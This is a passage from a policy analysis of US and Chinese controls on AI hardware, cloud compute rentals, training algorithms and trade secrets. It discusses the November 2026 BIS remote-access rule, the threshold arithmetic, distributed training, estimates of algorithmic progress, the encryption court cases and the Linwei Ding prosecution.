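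For the same reason, selling Nvidia chips to China would take few sales from Huawei in the short run and would mostly add to China's total supply. A million H200s would provide more computing power than all the chips Huawei will make in 2026. The case for selling them has to depend on the longer-term hope that Chinese developers who keep using Nvidia's software will never improve Huawei's.

By 2030 the memory shortage may have eased. Epoch calculates that, in an optimistic case for China, Huawei could then produce 12 to 18 million H100-equivalents a year. That would be at most 18% of what Epoch expects Nvidia to make in 2028, so the US would keep its lead. It would also be more than half of what Nvidia is making in 2026.

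## Can access to rented chips be controlled?

A Chinese company that cannot buy Nvidia's Blackwell chips has been able to rent them. The chips stay in a data centre in Malaysia, Japan or Virginia while the company's engineers use them from Shanghai. Until November 2026, US export rules barely restricted this arrangement.

### How a company trains a model on chips it never owns

The customer signs a contract for a cluster of chips, often for several years. Its engineers log in over an encrypted connection and copy their training program and data to the data centre's storage. The 14.8 trillion tokens used to train DeepSeek-V3 would take up roughly 60 terabytes as text, and a one-gigabit-per-second connection could transfer them in under a week. People can also carry the data in person. The *Wall Street Journal* reported in 2025 that engineers from a Chinese company had flown to Malaysia with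 suitcases full of hard drives.

The program then runs on all the chips while the engineers follow its progress from home. It regularly saves a copy of the unfinished model, so if there is a fault they lose hours of work instead of weeks. At the end they download the weights. For a model the size of DeepSeek-V3, the file is about 700 gigabytes and takes about an hour and a half to download on the same connection. No chip crosses a border, so customs officers have nothing to inspect.

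US export law regulates the movement of goods, software and technology, and BIS's 2009 opinion placed rented computing outside it. The law firm Wiley notes in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) that the bureau repeated this position in 2014. BIS similarly held that a foreigner's remote use of software on American servers was not an export, provided that they could not download the software and received no code, licence key or controlled technology.

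BIS did have indirect power over rentals abroad. When it licensed a chip for export, it could forbid the buyer to rent the chip to Chinese companies. *The Geopolitical Debates Over Controlling Cloud Compute* (Tan, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment study from May, found that the government had not historically used this power. It had even less control over chips inside the United States, because selling a chip to an American data centre is not an export, whoever rents the chip afterwards.

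### How much Chinese companies rent

Tan reports that INF Tech, a Shanghai start-up, used about 2,300 rented Blackwell chips in an Indonesian data centre to train systems for finance and science. Tencent, one of China's largest technology companies, agreed in December 2025 to pay $1.2 billion for access to 15,000 Blackwell B200s through a Japanese cloud provider. Epoch AI counts one Blackwell as 2.5 H100s, so the two contracts cover the equivalent of about 5,750 and 37,500 H100s. Tan also reports that Alibaba and ByteDance seem to have trained their most advanced models mainly on Nvidia chips in Southeast Asia. Chinese customers probably rent from data centres in the United States too, but Tan found much less information about this and suspects they prefer third countries, where American intelligence agencies have less access.

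Estimates of how much US compute China rents vary widely. King (2026), in *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?*, started with the roughly 20 million H100-equivalents that American chip companies sold between 2022 and the end of 2025. King subtracted the chips that went to China or to companies without a cloud business, those that American AI developers were using, and an allowance for smaller buyers. This left about 9 million available for rent, which sets an upper limit. Press reports of actual Chinese rentals supported a lower figure of 670,000, which King thinks is probably close to the truth. A simulation by analysts at ChinaTalk gave about a million.

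The lower figure is uncertain because it depends on what journalists found, and some of the capacity they reported may not yet have been running. Even so, it would add more than 60% to the computing power that Chinese companies had in China. It is also close to the 880,000 H100-equivalents that Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce in 2026, which makes renting about as important to Chinese developers as a year of Huawei's output.

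Forecasts made before the new rule predicted that rentals would grow quickly. ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (2026), a Russian trade report based on the *South China Morning Post*, puts them at about 1 million H100-equivalents for 2026 and 2.8 million by the end of 2027. *Chinese tech firms fear AI hits from US curbs after Nvidia fallout* (Chan, 2026) cites an October estimate by the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, that remote access could supply roughly a third of China's AI compute by then.

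### From identity checks to an export rule

The first attempt at control was a rule the Commerce Department proposed in January 2024. It would have required American cloud providers, and foreign companies reselling their services, to verify who their foreign customers were and who really owned them, as banks already do under "know your customer" rules. Providers would also have had to report foreign customers who trained large models that might help with cyberattacks, and the department could have barred particular customers. The department never finalised the rule, which would have given the government information about the market without requiring a licence for each rental.

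Congress has considered a bill, the Remote Access Security Act, that would let export law cover remote use of a controlled chip, whether the chip is in Malaysia or in Virginia. It would let BIS write rules for rentals and punish providers that broke them, but would not itself forbid any rental. The House of Representatives passed a version in 2024 that stalled in the Senate, and has since passed a revised one. Tan reports that the bill's sponsor, Mike Lawler, called cloud rentals the "weakest link" in the export controls.

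In June 2026 two members of the House, Josh Gottheimer and John Moolenaar, returned to identity checks. Their bill would make American cloud companies find out whether certain foreign organisations were using data centres in the United States to train AI models. According to Ripon Advance's *Moolenaar’s bipartisan bill would protect U.S. export controls for AI chips* (2026), it would also give providers the means to flag and report suspicious customers. The bill had no title or number when its sponsors announced it.

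The administration acted before Congress did. BIS published its interim rule on 19 November 2026, without waiting for new powers over services.

### What the November 2026 rule requires

The rule requires a licence for chips that an exporter knows will supply "significant" computing power to companies from Country Group D:5 or Macau. The location of the ultimate parent counts, so a Singapore subsidiary of Alibaba is a Chinese customer. In export law, "knowledge" includes being aware of a high probability, and officials can infer it from a deliberate failure to ask, so ignoring an obvious warning sign does not protect a seller.

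"Significant" means more than 12 million in aggregate total processing performance (TPP) across all the chips concerned. Morrison Foerster explains that the count covers a single data centre or several "linked" ones, which share resources, balance work between them and copy data as a unified whole. An operator therefore can't avoid the threshold by dividing a cluster between two connected buildings. BIS describes access for "an entity", while Morrison Foerster writes of "companies", so it is less clear whether a data centre with ten small Chinese customers should count their access separately or together. The firm advises the industry to comment on the counting method before the consultation closes in January.

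The control also applies after a chip is sold. A Thai operator that bought chips for local customers needs a licence before it can switch them to a Chinese customer above the threshold, even if it bought them second-hand. The control still applies when the chips are built into a foreign-made server. US export law often exempts foreign goods that contain only a small share of American parts, but this control has no such exemption.

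Data centres that already serve such customers have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence to continue. If they continue without one, they "face future export restrictions". That threat matters only to operators that want more American chips, but nearly all large ones do.

The rule exempts commercial recommender systems, which choose the products or videos that an online shop or social network shows to each user. BIS considers them a smaller threat to national security. The exemption spares a lot of ordinary business, but it makes the rule harder to apply, because the same chips can train a language model. ByteDance, for example, develops both recommender systems and language models. A provider that relies on the exemption has to know both who the customer is and what they are running.

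The rule requires licences for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, including for transfers of chips within those countries. The Commerce Secretary can add other countries to the list. The Commerce Department says it will watch for governments that tolerate evasion and may respond by imposing import restrictions or lowering the country's status under the export rules.

The last part tightens the Bureau of Industry and Security's due-diligence rule of January 2025, under which an advanced chip from an unapproved designer is presumed to be a restricted AI chip. It gives foundries fewer ways to rebut that presumption when the designer or its parent comes from a country that needs a licence for AI chips. This makes it harder for a Chinese company that has lost its rented Nvidia chips to have its own chips made abroad.

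### What 12 million TPP can train

An H100 has a TPP of 15,832, so 12 million TPP equals about 758 H100s. It equals roughly 300 Blackwell chips, or just over four of Nvidia's standard racks. At about $40,000 a chip, the Blackwells would cost around $12 million, a small sum in this industry.

Dividing the TPP by 16 gives the speed for the 16-bit numbers common in training. If the chips average 40% of that speed, the middle of the usual range for large runs, a month's work is:

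12,000,000 ÷ 16 = 750,000 trillion operations a second

7.5 × 10^17 × 0.4 × 2.63 × 10^6 seconds ≈ 8 × 10^23 FLOP a month

| Training run | Total FLOP | Time on a cluster at the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 3.3 × 10^24 | About 4 months |
| Run at the level where EU law presumes "systemic risk" | 10^25 | About 13 months |
| Run at the reporting level in Executive Order 14110 | 10^26 | More than 10 years |
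| Grok 4 | 5 × 10^26 | More than 50 years |

DeepSeek's own records provide a check on the first row. The company used 2.788 million chip-hours on H800s, which have the same TPP as H100s, so 758 chips would have needed 153 days, or five months. The estimate of four months is slightly too short, but close enough. Training with 8-bit numbers can be up to twice as fast in theory, but DeepSeek already used them for much of its work.

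The threshold would stop a Chinese developer from using one overseas site to train a model on the scale of the largest American ones. It would also cover the contracts that Tan describes. INF Tech's chips were more than seven times the limit, and Tencent's about 50 times. Chinese companies would need nearly 900 clusters below the threshold to replace what they rent, even by King's lower estimate.

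A patient developer could still train another DeepSeek-V3 without anyone applying for a licence. At $2 per chip-hour, the price DeepSeek assumed in its published costs, the cluster would rent for about $1.1 million a month. Smaller jobs, such as adapting an existing open-weight model or running a finished one for customers, are easier still. V3 dates from 2024, so matching it does not put a developer at the frontier, but better training methods will let the same 758 chips produce more capable models each year.

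A larger gap is in the United States itself. The rule covers exports, re-exports and transfers abroad, so it does not apply when an American company buys chips for a data centre in Virginia. A Chinese customer refused in Malaysia could try to rent those chips instead. Tan warned of this before the rule came out and recommended closing both routes at once. The two bills in Congress would cover American data centres, so the November rule has not made them redundant.

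### What a provider can see and switch off

A provider knows who signed the contract, who pays, how many chips the customer has reserved and how long they have been busy, because it needs this information to run its business and send a bill. From the last two, it can calculate an upper limit on the FLOP used without reading the customer's data. It can usually measure electricity use and network traffic too. Training tends to keep thousands of chips busy for weeks, with regular bursts of messages between them, whereas the load from running a finished model rises and falls with user demand.

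These signs do not identify the model or its purpose. A provider might have to inspect the customer's programs to tell a large recommender from a language model with confidence. Tan notes that cloud providers generally say they do not monitor what customers run, partly to protect customers' privacy, although they have the technical means. Some customers rent whole machines and install their own software, so the provider can observe less. The provider may also learn little from the customer's name, since a Chinese company can rent through a shell company and hide its location behind a private network.

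One advantage of controlling rented chips rather than sold ones is that access can be revoked. A smuggled H100 works until it breaks, but a provider can close an account and assign its chips to someone else the same day. A government that discovers a false customer can therefore stop the work without finding or seizing any hardware.

Closing an account does not recover a model that the customer has already downloaded. A customer who loses access partway through a training run may have saved a recent copy of the model, and can continue training elsewhere if another provider has enough chips available. Cutting off access is most useful during a long training run on a cluster too large to replace quickly, and much less useful against small runs.

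Tan presents an argument for leaving Chinese access alone for now, which is that the United States can use cloud controls only once and should save them until Chinese AI becomes more threatening. Holding a threat in reserve can give it bargaining value. But while the government waits, Chinese companies finish their models and keep the weights, so a later cut-off would affect only the next generation of models.

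### Enforcement, law and the cost to others

BIS has few people to enforce all this. Tan cites assessments by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, that the bureau was already stretched by its work on physical exports. The Megaspeed case shows how slowly it can move. Commerce opened its investigation in 2024 and sent agents to the company in June 2025, according to ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026). It put Megaspeed and six other Southeast Asian organisations on the Entity List on 23 November 2026, according to Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*. President Trump suggested another cause of the delay, that the Commerce Secretary may have held back to avoid a "blow up" with China.

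The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) did not write the rule it must now enforce. Its *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) credits the Treasury Department and the National Security Council. Stan quotes a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations: "I have never seen a BIS rule that was not written by BIS."

Supporters of the rule can reply that it moves much of the work to data centres, which have to identify their customers or risk losing their supply of chips. The high threshold also helps, because far fewer customers rent clusters of several hundred advanced chips than use cloud services overall. But the rule again relies on companies to investigate customers they profit from. It needs occasional inspections, and penalties large enough to outweigh a contract like Tencent's.

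Lawyers also dispute some of the rule's claims about the legal status of earlier data centres that served Chinese companies, which Morrison Foerster calls "significant but contestable". A provider accused over an old contract could cite the 2009 and 2014 opinions. The government has a stronger case on future contracts, because it is regulating the export and use of chips, as it has for years. BIS calls the new control "a logical extension of existing controls". But an agency rule is easier to undo than an act of Congress. The AI Diffusion Rule was dropped within four months of publication, and an operator planning a data centre for the next decade may wonder whether this rule will last longer.

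Much of the cost falls on countries that did not choose the policy. The Korean news report *美, 동남아 데이터센터 정조준…중국 AI 반도체 우회 사용 차단* (박, 2026) quotes Ong Kian Ming, a former deputy trade minister of Malaysia, who expects less demand for AI computing at existing and planned data centres in Southeast Asia, with Malaysia especially exposed. Tan writes that Chinese customers had reserved much of the region's capacity on five- to seven-year contracts. Operators who relied on those contracts to borrow money could be left with expensive empty buildings.

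The American government responds that it has not banned sales to these countries and that operators can apply for licences. American companies, which are investing more than $21 billion in Malaysia, Indonesia and Thailand, can also keep importing chips there if the exporter files reports. This protects some of the host countries' growth, but it favours American owners over local ones, so it will do little to ease the resentment. Malaysia's government said on 12 November that it was considering a law to oversee data centres and their use of advanced chips. Such a law could help the United States, since local inspectors can visit buildings that American officials cannot enter without permission.

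Critics also expect data-centre owners to switch to Chinese chips so that they don't have to tell the US government who is renting them. For now, Huawei has few chips to spare for export, and David Feith notes in a Hudson Institute publication that its new Ascend 950PR still lags behind Nvidia's H100 from 2022. A data centre that switched to keep its Chinese tenants would have trouble getting enough chips and would have less to offer its other customers. That may change around 2030 if Chinese production grows as its supporters hope.

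Retaliation could come much sooner. In 2025, the United States extended export controls to majority-owned subsidiaries of listed Chinese companies. China responded with broad restrictions on rare earths, and both sides then suspended their measures for a year. China makes 93% of the world's magnets, according to Tan, and American weapons need them. Beijing has called the new rule "economic coercion".

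Restricting rentals could also deprive the US government of intelligence. US law allows it to collect information about foreigners from American cloud providers, which gives it a chance to learn what Chinese developers can do when they rent from those providers. This is a better argument for allowing rentals from American companies than from foreign ones, and Chinese companies seem to have avoided American providers because of this surveillance risk.

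Rhodium Group, a research firm, compared a policy that steers Chinese customers towards large American cloud companies with a strict one. The strict version enforces controls on remote access and smuggling, and also ends licences for H200 sales to China. Rhodium estimates how much more computing power the United States would have than Chinese companies could use, including what they rent:

| Chinese chip production by 2030 | US lead if China rents from American clouds | US lead under strict controls |
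|---|---|---|
| Weak growth | 5 times | 17 times |
| Strong growth | 3 times | 5 times |

For 2027, Rhodium expects strict controls to double the lead from 6 times to 12 times. These figures combine the effects of several measures, so stopping rentals accounts for only part of the change. They suggest that cutting off access has the most lasting effect when China cannot make enough chips to replace the computing power it loses.

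Chan reports that Tencent's president, Martin Lau, told investors the rule "sets everyone back in China" and would probably delay the company's next models. Alibaba warned that it could affect plans for data centres abroad. Nvidia said in the same week that it was no longer shipping H200s, which closed off another source of supply for the time being. Forecasts that companies make days after a rule appears are weak evidence of its effects, though, and the deadline for data centres is still more than two months away.

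### Training spread over many sites

A developer who needs more than 758 H100s could rent several smaller clusters from unrelated providers, each below the threshold. No provider would know about the others. Tan lists this among the ways to hide the total size of a training run. The definition of linked data centres seems to cover a company that connects its own sites. It is less certain whether it also covers unrelated sites connected only by the customer's software, and a provider can hardly have "knowledge" of a link that its customer conceals.

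Dispersed training is difficult because the copies of the model at different sites have to be kept identical. In the usual method, each site trains its own copy on different text, and all the sites combine their adjustments after each step. For a model with 100 billion parameters, one set of adjustments takes up about 200 gigabytes in 16-bit numbers. Sending it over a connection of 10 gigabits a second takes at least 160 seconds. A cluster at the threshold could finish the arithmetic for a step of 4 million tokens in about 8 seconds, so its chips would be idle 95% of the time.

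One way to reduce communication between sites is DiLoCo, a method Google DeepMind published in 2023. Each site trains separately for hundreds of steps before the sites combine their changes. With 500 steps between exchanges, the cluster in this example would train for over an hour and then wait less than three minutes. In DeepMind's tests, training this way on eight groups of chips worked as well as communicating at every step. The models had at most 400 million parameters, however, so the method may not work as well for a model hundreds of times larger.

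In 2024 the company Prime Intellect used a version of the method to train a model with 10 billion parameters on a trillion tokens, using machines on three continents. By the usual formula, the training took about 6 × 10^22 FLOP, about 55 times less than was used for DeepSeek-V3. Large companies have trained much bigger models across several data centres. Google did so for its first Gemini Ultra model, for example, but it owned the sites and had very fast connections between them.

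A secret customer has to find enough sites as well as solve the engineering problem. If every cluster stayed just below the threshold and lost no time to communication, a run of 10^26 FLOP would take about 32 clusters four months, and matching Grok 4 in that time would take about 160. Each contract requires a plausible tenant, and each additional provider increases the risk of discovery. A government could improve its chances of detecting this by making providers report customers whose use is well below the threshold and adding up the results, much as the 2024 proposal would have done for American companies, but it would still have to find the real owner behind each name.

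Splitting training across sites therefore weakens the control most for runs somewhat larger than DeepSeek-V3's, which need only a few sites. Three clusters could complete a run of 10^25 FLOP in a little over four months.

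## Can algorithms and research ideas be controlled?

DiLoCo, the method that makes it practical to spread training over distant sites, was published in a paper that anyone can read. A government cannot take back a method once it is published, although it can still count a developer's chips and question its cloud provider.

In AI, "software" can mean published ideas, know-how or code. Published ideas, such as the transformer, are available to anyone who can follow the paper. Know-how is what a laboratory has learned and kept to itself, such as which settings keep a large training run stable, which mixtures of text work best and which promising experiments failed. Code is the program that trains the model and divides the work among thousands of chips. Its owner can restrict access to it, but an employee with access can copy it in minutes.

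A published idea may be of little use without the know-how to make it work. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) found it nearly impossible to train larger transformers with stochastic gradient descent, an old and simple technique, unless the text was processed in small batches. Researchers long believed the technique was inherently worse than newer ones. Another group has since almost closed the gap by finding the right settings.

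### How one method spread

In October 2024 Keller Jordan, who had founded a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible, posted the code for Muon, a new optimiser. An optimiser is the rule a training program uses to turn a model's errors into adjustments to its parameters. The usual optimiser, AdamW, sets the size of each parameter's adjustment separately. Muon treats a layer's parameters as a single table of numbers. It averages the recent adjustments to the table, rescales the result so that a few strong patterns do not dominate, and applies it.

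Four months later Moonshot AI, a Beijing company, reported that Muon needed only about half as much computing as AdamW to reach the same result. Its engineers had to add two corrections to make the method work on larger models, and they published those too. In July 2025, nine months after Jordan's post, Moonshot released Kimi K2, which has a trillion parameters and uses 32 billion of them for each token. The model was trained on 15.5 trillion tokens with a version of Muon. By the usual formula, that took about 3 × 10^24 FLOP, nearly as much as DeepSeek-V3. In August, Beren (2025) observed in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* that Muon was starting to displace AdamW more widely.

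No authority could have recalled Muon once it was public. People in many countries had copies of the code, Moonshot had an improved version, and anyone who understood the principle could have written the program again. If the US government had banned Muon's export in February 2025, the ban would have restricted American researchers and hardly anyone else.

### How fast methods improve

Researchers measure a better method by how much computing it saves. If the new method reaches a certain score with 10^23 FLOP and the older one needed 3 × 10^23, the efficiency gain is 3. A developer's "effective compute" is its actual compute multiplied by this gain.

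The standard estimate for several years came from Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*. They collected more than 200 published results on two text-prediction tests from 2012 to 2023 and fitted a statistical model relating performance to compute and date. They estimated that the compute needed to reach a given performance halved about every 8 months, with a 95% confidence interval of 5 to 14 months. That is an efficiency gain of 2.8 times a year, or about 22,000 times over the period.

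In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, Anson Ho has since pointed out a serious weakness in this work. Its model relied on the plainly false assumption that every laboratory had equally good methods at any given time. A critic, Parker Whitfill, calculated that this error could have made progress look up to nine times too fast.

Gundlach and colleagues tested the 22,000 figure by changing one component of a small transformer at a time and measuring how much compute it needed to reach the same accuracy. Multiplying the separate gains gave a 21.7-fold improvement over the LSTM, the design that transformers replaced. Combining the improvements in one model gave only a 7.9-fold gain because their effects partly overlapped. Adding other researchers' estimates for better data, mixture-of-experts designs and ways of dividing text into tokens raised the total to 76-fold, still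 nearly 300 times smaller than the 22,000 figure.

The explanation they propose is that some methods save more as the training run grows. They trained LSTMs and transformers of several sizes, none above 29 million parameters. At an easy accuracy target the transformer was 7.9 times as efficient, and at a harder one 29 times. They extended the trend to a typical large run of 2023, at 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP:

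352 (LSTM to transformer) × 3.7 (better balance of model size and data) × 2.6 (everything else) ≈ 3,400

The first two changes account for 88% of the total gain on a logarithmic scale. The remaining 2.6-fold gain, spread over 11 years, amounts to about 9% a year, according to *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026). If this is right, a developer with a few chips gains much less from a published breakthrough than one with a large cluster, so limiting a country's chips also limits what it can gain from other people's papers.

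That conclusion depends on a long extrapolation. Epoch AI notes that the LSTM experiments stopped below 10^17 FLOP, about five orders of magnitude short of the runs they are meant to explain. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) suggests instead that researchers found methods suited to large compute budgets because they had large compute budgets. Researchers with few chips might look for different methods and find them.

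Better data may also account for much of what people call algorithmic progress. In *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, Patel and Han (2026) took an openly published training recipe and a public dataset for each year from 2019 to 2025, trained small models on the combinations, and scored them on ten fairly easy tests. With up to 10^19 FLOP per run, newer data gave a 12-fold gain and newer recipes a 3.7-fold gain. Patel and Han warn against dismissing the recipes, because much of the research behind them made very large runs possible, and because small models probably benefit more than large ones from carefully filtered text.

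Jordan's contest better isolates the effect of methods, because it fixes the data and the accuracy target and keeps the model almost the same size. Contestants must publish how they set each record. Gundlach's *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* (2026) found a gain of about 1.6 times a year, though some of the tricks work only on models of the size used in the contest.

Other approaches give higher figures. *The Price of Progress* (2025) started from the falling price of running open models and removed the effect of cheaper hardware. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* estimated how quickly the computing power needed to train a model to an existing level of ability falls. Ho's own best guess, which includes the later stages of training, is 10 times a year, with an 80% chance that the true figure is between 2 and 50.

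| Estimate | Evidence | Gain per year |
|---|---|---|
| Patel and Han | Small runs with each year's recipe and data | 1.6 times (recipes alone, 1.2) |
| Gundlach | Speed contest with fixed data | 1.6 times |
| Gundlach and colleagues | Small experiments, extrapolated to 2023 | 2.1 times |
| Ho and colleagues | Published results, 2012–2023 | 2.8 times |
| *The Price of Progress* | Prices of running open models | About 3 times |
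| Epoch AI | Ho's judgement, all training stages | About 10 times |
| MIRI | Smallest run matching an existing ability | About 60 times |

Much of the spread comes from measuring different things. The low figures mostly isolate published methods at small scale, while the high ones include better data and training on other models' answers. The catch-up rate, which is the fastest and least certain, is the relevant one for a government that wants to know how soon others can reproduce a particular ability.

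### Published information and the encryption cases

US export law does not control ideas once they are public. The exclusion for published information also covers manuscripts intended for publication, so an author can send one to foreign co-authors, editors and reviewers without a licence. A separate exclusion covers fundamental research, meaning research whose results scientists ordinarily share. Under these rules, Keller Jordan did not need permission to post the Muon optimizer.

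The regulations cover unpublished methods, but an owner needs a licence to export one only if it fits a category on the control list or the recipient or use is restricted. BIS can add categories, and in January 2020 it added one for software that automates the analysis of satellite images. In *AI Export Controls*, Cremean (2026) interprets the Export Control Reform Act as allowing controls on commercial AI with military uses, and treats the open-source nature of AI software as a complication.

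The US government has tried before to license the publication of software. In the early 1990s it classed strong encryption programs as munitions. Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student at Berkeley, had written one called Snuffle and wanted to publish the code with a paper explaining it. The State Department told him to get a licence, and he sued in 1995.

A federal appeals court ruled for Bernstein in May 1999, by two votes to one. The government argued that it was regulating what the code did when a computer ran it, not what it expressed. The majority answered that programmers read source code and use it to convey ideas precisely, much as mathematicians use equations, so the Constitution's protection of free speech applied. A rule that makes an author get permission before publishing is a "prior restraint", which American courts rarely accept. The encryption rules let officials refuse a licence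 on broad grounds of national security, and they lacked two safeguards the majority considered essential, a firm deadline for decisions and review by a court.

The ruling never became settled precedent because the court withdrew it to rehear the case before more judges. In January 2000, before the rehearing, the government relaxed its rules to let authors post encryption source code online if they notified it. That April, a different appeals court ruled in a case brought by the law professor Peter Junger. It held that source code is protected speech, but that national security can sometimes outweigh that protection. The Supreme Court has never decided the question. A future rule with narrow categories, short deadlines and a right of appeal would be more likely to survive a court challenge than the encryption rules were. It is uncertain how judges would treat a file of model weights, since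 people do not read weights to learn ideas.

The controls were also failing in practice. They covered programs on disk but not in print, so the makers of PGP, a popular encryption program, published its source code as books. Volunteers in Europe scanned the pages and rebuilt the program. Any licensing rule for training methods would be similarly hard to enforce, because a researcher can explain a method in a lecture.

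### China's draft list

On 16 October 2026, China's commerce and science ministries proposed adding 40 technologies to the country's catalogue of prohibited and restricted exports. Twenty-three concern AI and cover large models, agents, computing clusters and information processing, according to the commerce ministry's announcement, *商务部 科技部公告2026年第48号* (MOFCOM, 2026).

The catalogue has included AI since August 2020. Clifford Chance's *The Legal Landscape for Artificial Intelligence in Mainland China* recounts that the ministry added technology for recommending content to individual users that month, three weeks after President Trump issued an order against TikTok's owner, ByteDance. The addition gave Beijing a say in any sale of TikTok's recommendation software.

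The new draft covers much more. Of the 40 technologies, it would ban the export of 14 and require a licence for the other 26. According to *商务部详解修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》* (2026), from China's state news agency Xinhua, the banned technologies include AI that writes and mutates malicious code, and those needing a licence include AI that helps find software vulnerabilities. Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) reports two more bans, one on the core technology of large models trained on sensitive national data and one on the core technology of agents that serve defence, core government work or critical infrastructure.

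The exemptions are wide. The controls do not cover technology already public through open-source releases or academic papers, services that foreigners use through a website, an app or a programming interface, or small versions of a model that run on a user's own device. Installing a restricted model on computers abroad would count as an export, but a company using its own overseas cloud could get an automatic licence.

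Open-sourcing a restricted technology for the first time would also need a licence. Xinhua reports that the ministry would grant these licences automatically, more or less on filing. Under the American exclusion, by contrast, an author files nothing. Chinese officials would learn of a release before it happened, and they could later end automatic approval without creating a new control.

The ministries took comments until 15 November. Until a final list takes effect, exporters must register before they sell a listed technology abroad, license it to a foreign user or let a foreign owner take control of it, even if the deal is already under way. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026), a Reuters report, suggests that distinguishing services from transfers would let DeepSeek and Alibaba keep expanding abroad while officials watch the more sensitive deals.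 The ministry says the controls are partly meant to prevent misuse and are not aimed at any country.

China and the United States therefore have more similar policies than their political differences would suggest. Neither restricts published work, but both can restrict what a company has not yet disclosed.

### How long a laboratory can keep a secret

An owner's secrecy does more than any licence to control an unpublished method. OpenAI left GPT-4's size and design out of its report on the model, citing competition and safety. In April 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that Google DeepMind was waiting six months before publishing papers it considered strategically important.

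These secrets have some value. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026) compared 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025 on a broad test of knowledge and reasoning. It separated the effects of training compute, release date and developer. Methods that spread across the field gave a 7.5-fold gain in efficiency over the period. Microsoft got about 60 times as much from its compute as small developers did, and DeepSeek got 2.3 times as much.

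Among the best models, however, compute explained 80 to 90% of performance. The compute behind the top model grew nearly 5,000-fold, which far outweighed any company's special technique. "Secret sauce" in this study also includes good data and help from stronger models. The developer with the highest score specialises in small models. Efficiency varied by a factor of 41 between models from the same company, so even a company's own staff do not seem to have a method that works every time.

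Estimates of how long a secret lasts are mostly informed guesses. In *How useful is the information you get from working inside an AI company?*, written for the safety group Redwood Research, Buck and Anders guess that an insider's knowledge is worth about as much as seeing 2.5 months into the future. That figure concerns information useful for safety and comes from a well-connected outsider who hears a lot of gossip. Staff at AI companies gave similar answers.

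The best-documented case is the reasoning model, which writes out long chains of intermediate steps before it answers. OpenAI had the method by November 2023 and released its first such model, o1, in September 2024. In January 2025, DeepSeek published a rival, R1, with a description of its training. The method therefore stayed secret for about ten months before o1's release and four months after it. *Keeping up with the GPTs* (Epoch AI, 2026) puts the scale of R1's training at perhaps a tenth of o1's, though the figure for o1 is speculative. It also reports that a few academics had nearly reproduced AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, within seven months of its release. In both cases, other researchers could see that something worked and so knew where to focus their efforts.

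Some findings are hard to hide because other laboratories' routine experiments will reveal them. In 2022 DeepMind published a rule known as Chinchilla, which says that a developer should increase a model's parameters and its training text in step, at about 20 tokens per parameter. Put into the formula for training compute, with N for the number of parameters, this gives:

training FLOP ≈ 6 × N × 20N = 120N²

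The best model size for a budget of 5.9 × 10^23 FLOP is therefore about 70 billion parameters, the size of the model DeepMind trained to test the rule. Earlier advice from OpenAI had led developers to build models that were too large for the amount of text used to train them. But according to Buck and Anders, people at both OpenAI and Anthropic knew the better rule before DeepMind published it.

A trade secret never expires, unlike a patent, but the law lets competitors work out the secret for themselves or take a product apart to find it, as *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem* (2026) explains. Courts can still punish theft, and AI companies add contracts that forbid customers to reverse-engineer their models.

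### The Ding case

Linwei Ding, a Chinese software engineer, joined Google in 2019. According to China Money Network's *US Sanctions Five Chinese Entities Involved in Theft of Google Trade Secrets* (2026), Ding copied more than 2,000 pages of confidential material to a personal cloud account between May 2022 and April 2023. The files described the hardware and the software platform that let Google's data centres train large models. During that time Ding was discussing a job as chief technology officer of a Chinese start-up, and he later founded his own AI company. He told potential investors that he could build a supercomputer by copying and modifying Google's technology. In December 2023, less than two weeks before resigning, he downloaded the files to his own computer.

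Police arrested Ding in March 2024, and in January 2026 a San Francisco jury convicted him of seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets. In August the judge threw out the espionage counts because prosecutors had not shown that Ding intended or knew that the theft would benefit the Chinese government. Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026) reports that the judge upheld the theft counts, each of which carries up to ten years in prison. The judge called the theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble", according to Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*. Ding is appealing, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*. On 19 October the US government imposed sanctions that bar Americans from buying significant stakes in Ding's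 company and in four entities linked to MiraclePlus, a Chinese start-up investor.

The case shows that prosecutors can win without proving that a foreign government was involved. But prosecution is slow. The arrest came almost two years after the first copying, and the verdict nearly four years after it, while a method in this field may stay secret for only months. The theft was also clumsy, so it should have been among the easier ones to catch. The threat of prison may deter other employees, but it does little to deter a thief who is already abroad.

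### Whether to restrict research

One argument against restricting research is that much of it needs little equipment. Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, examined 36 innovations used in Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. Half of them would still have been possible if no researcher could use more than eight H100s. Jordan's contest also uses eight H100s, which cost about $240,000 to buy. Inspectors could not find every group with eight chips. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) notes that few governments try to monitor or shape algorithmic research, because doing so is politically and practically difficult.

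A country that closed off its research would also lose what it learns from others. American laboratories read the open literature, including DeepSeek's papers, and their engineers could use Moonshot's corrections to Muon as soon as Moonshot published them. Epoch AI doubts that copying helps developers with few chips much more than it helps those with many. Even a developer who learned a rival's method on the day of release would need perhaps three months to train a new model with it.

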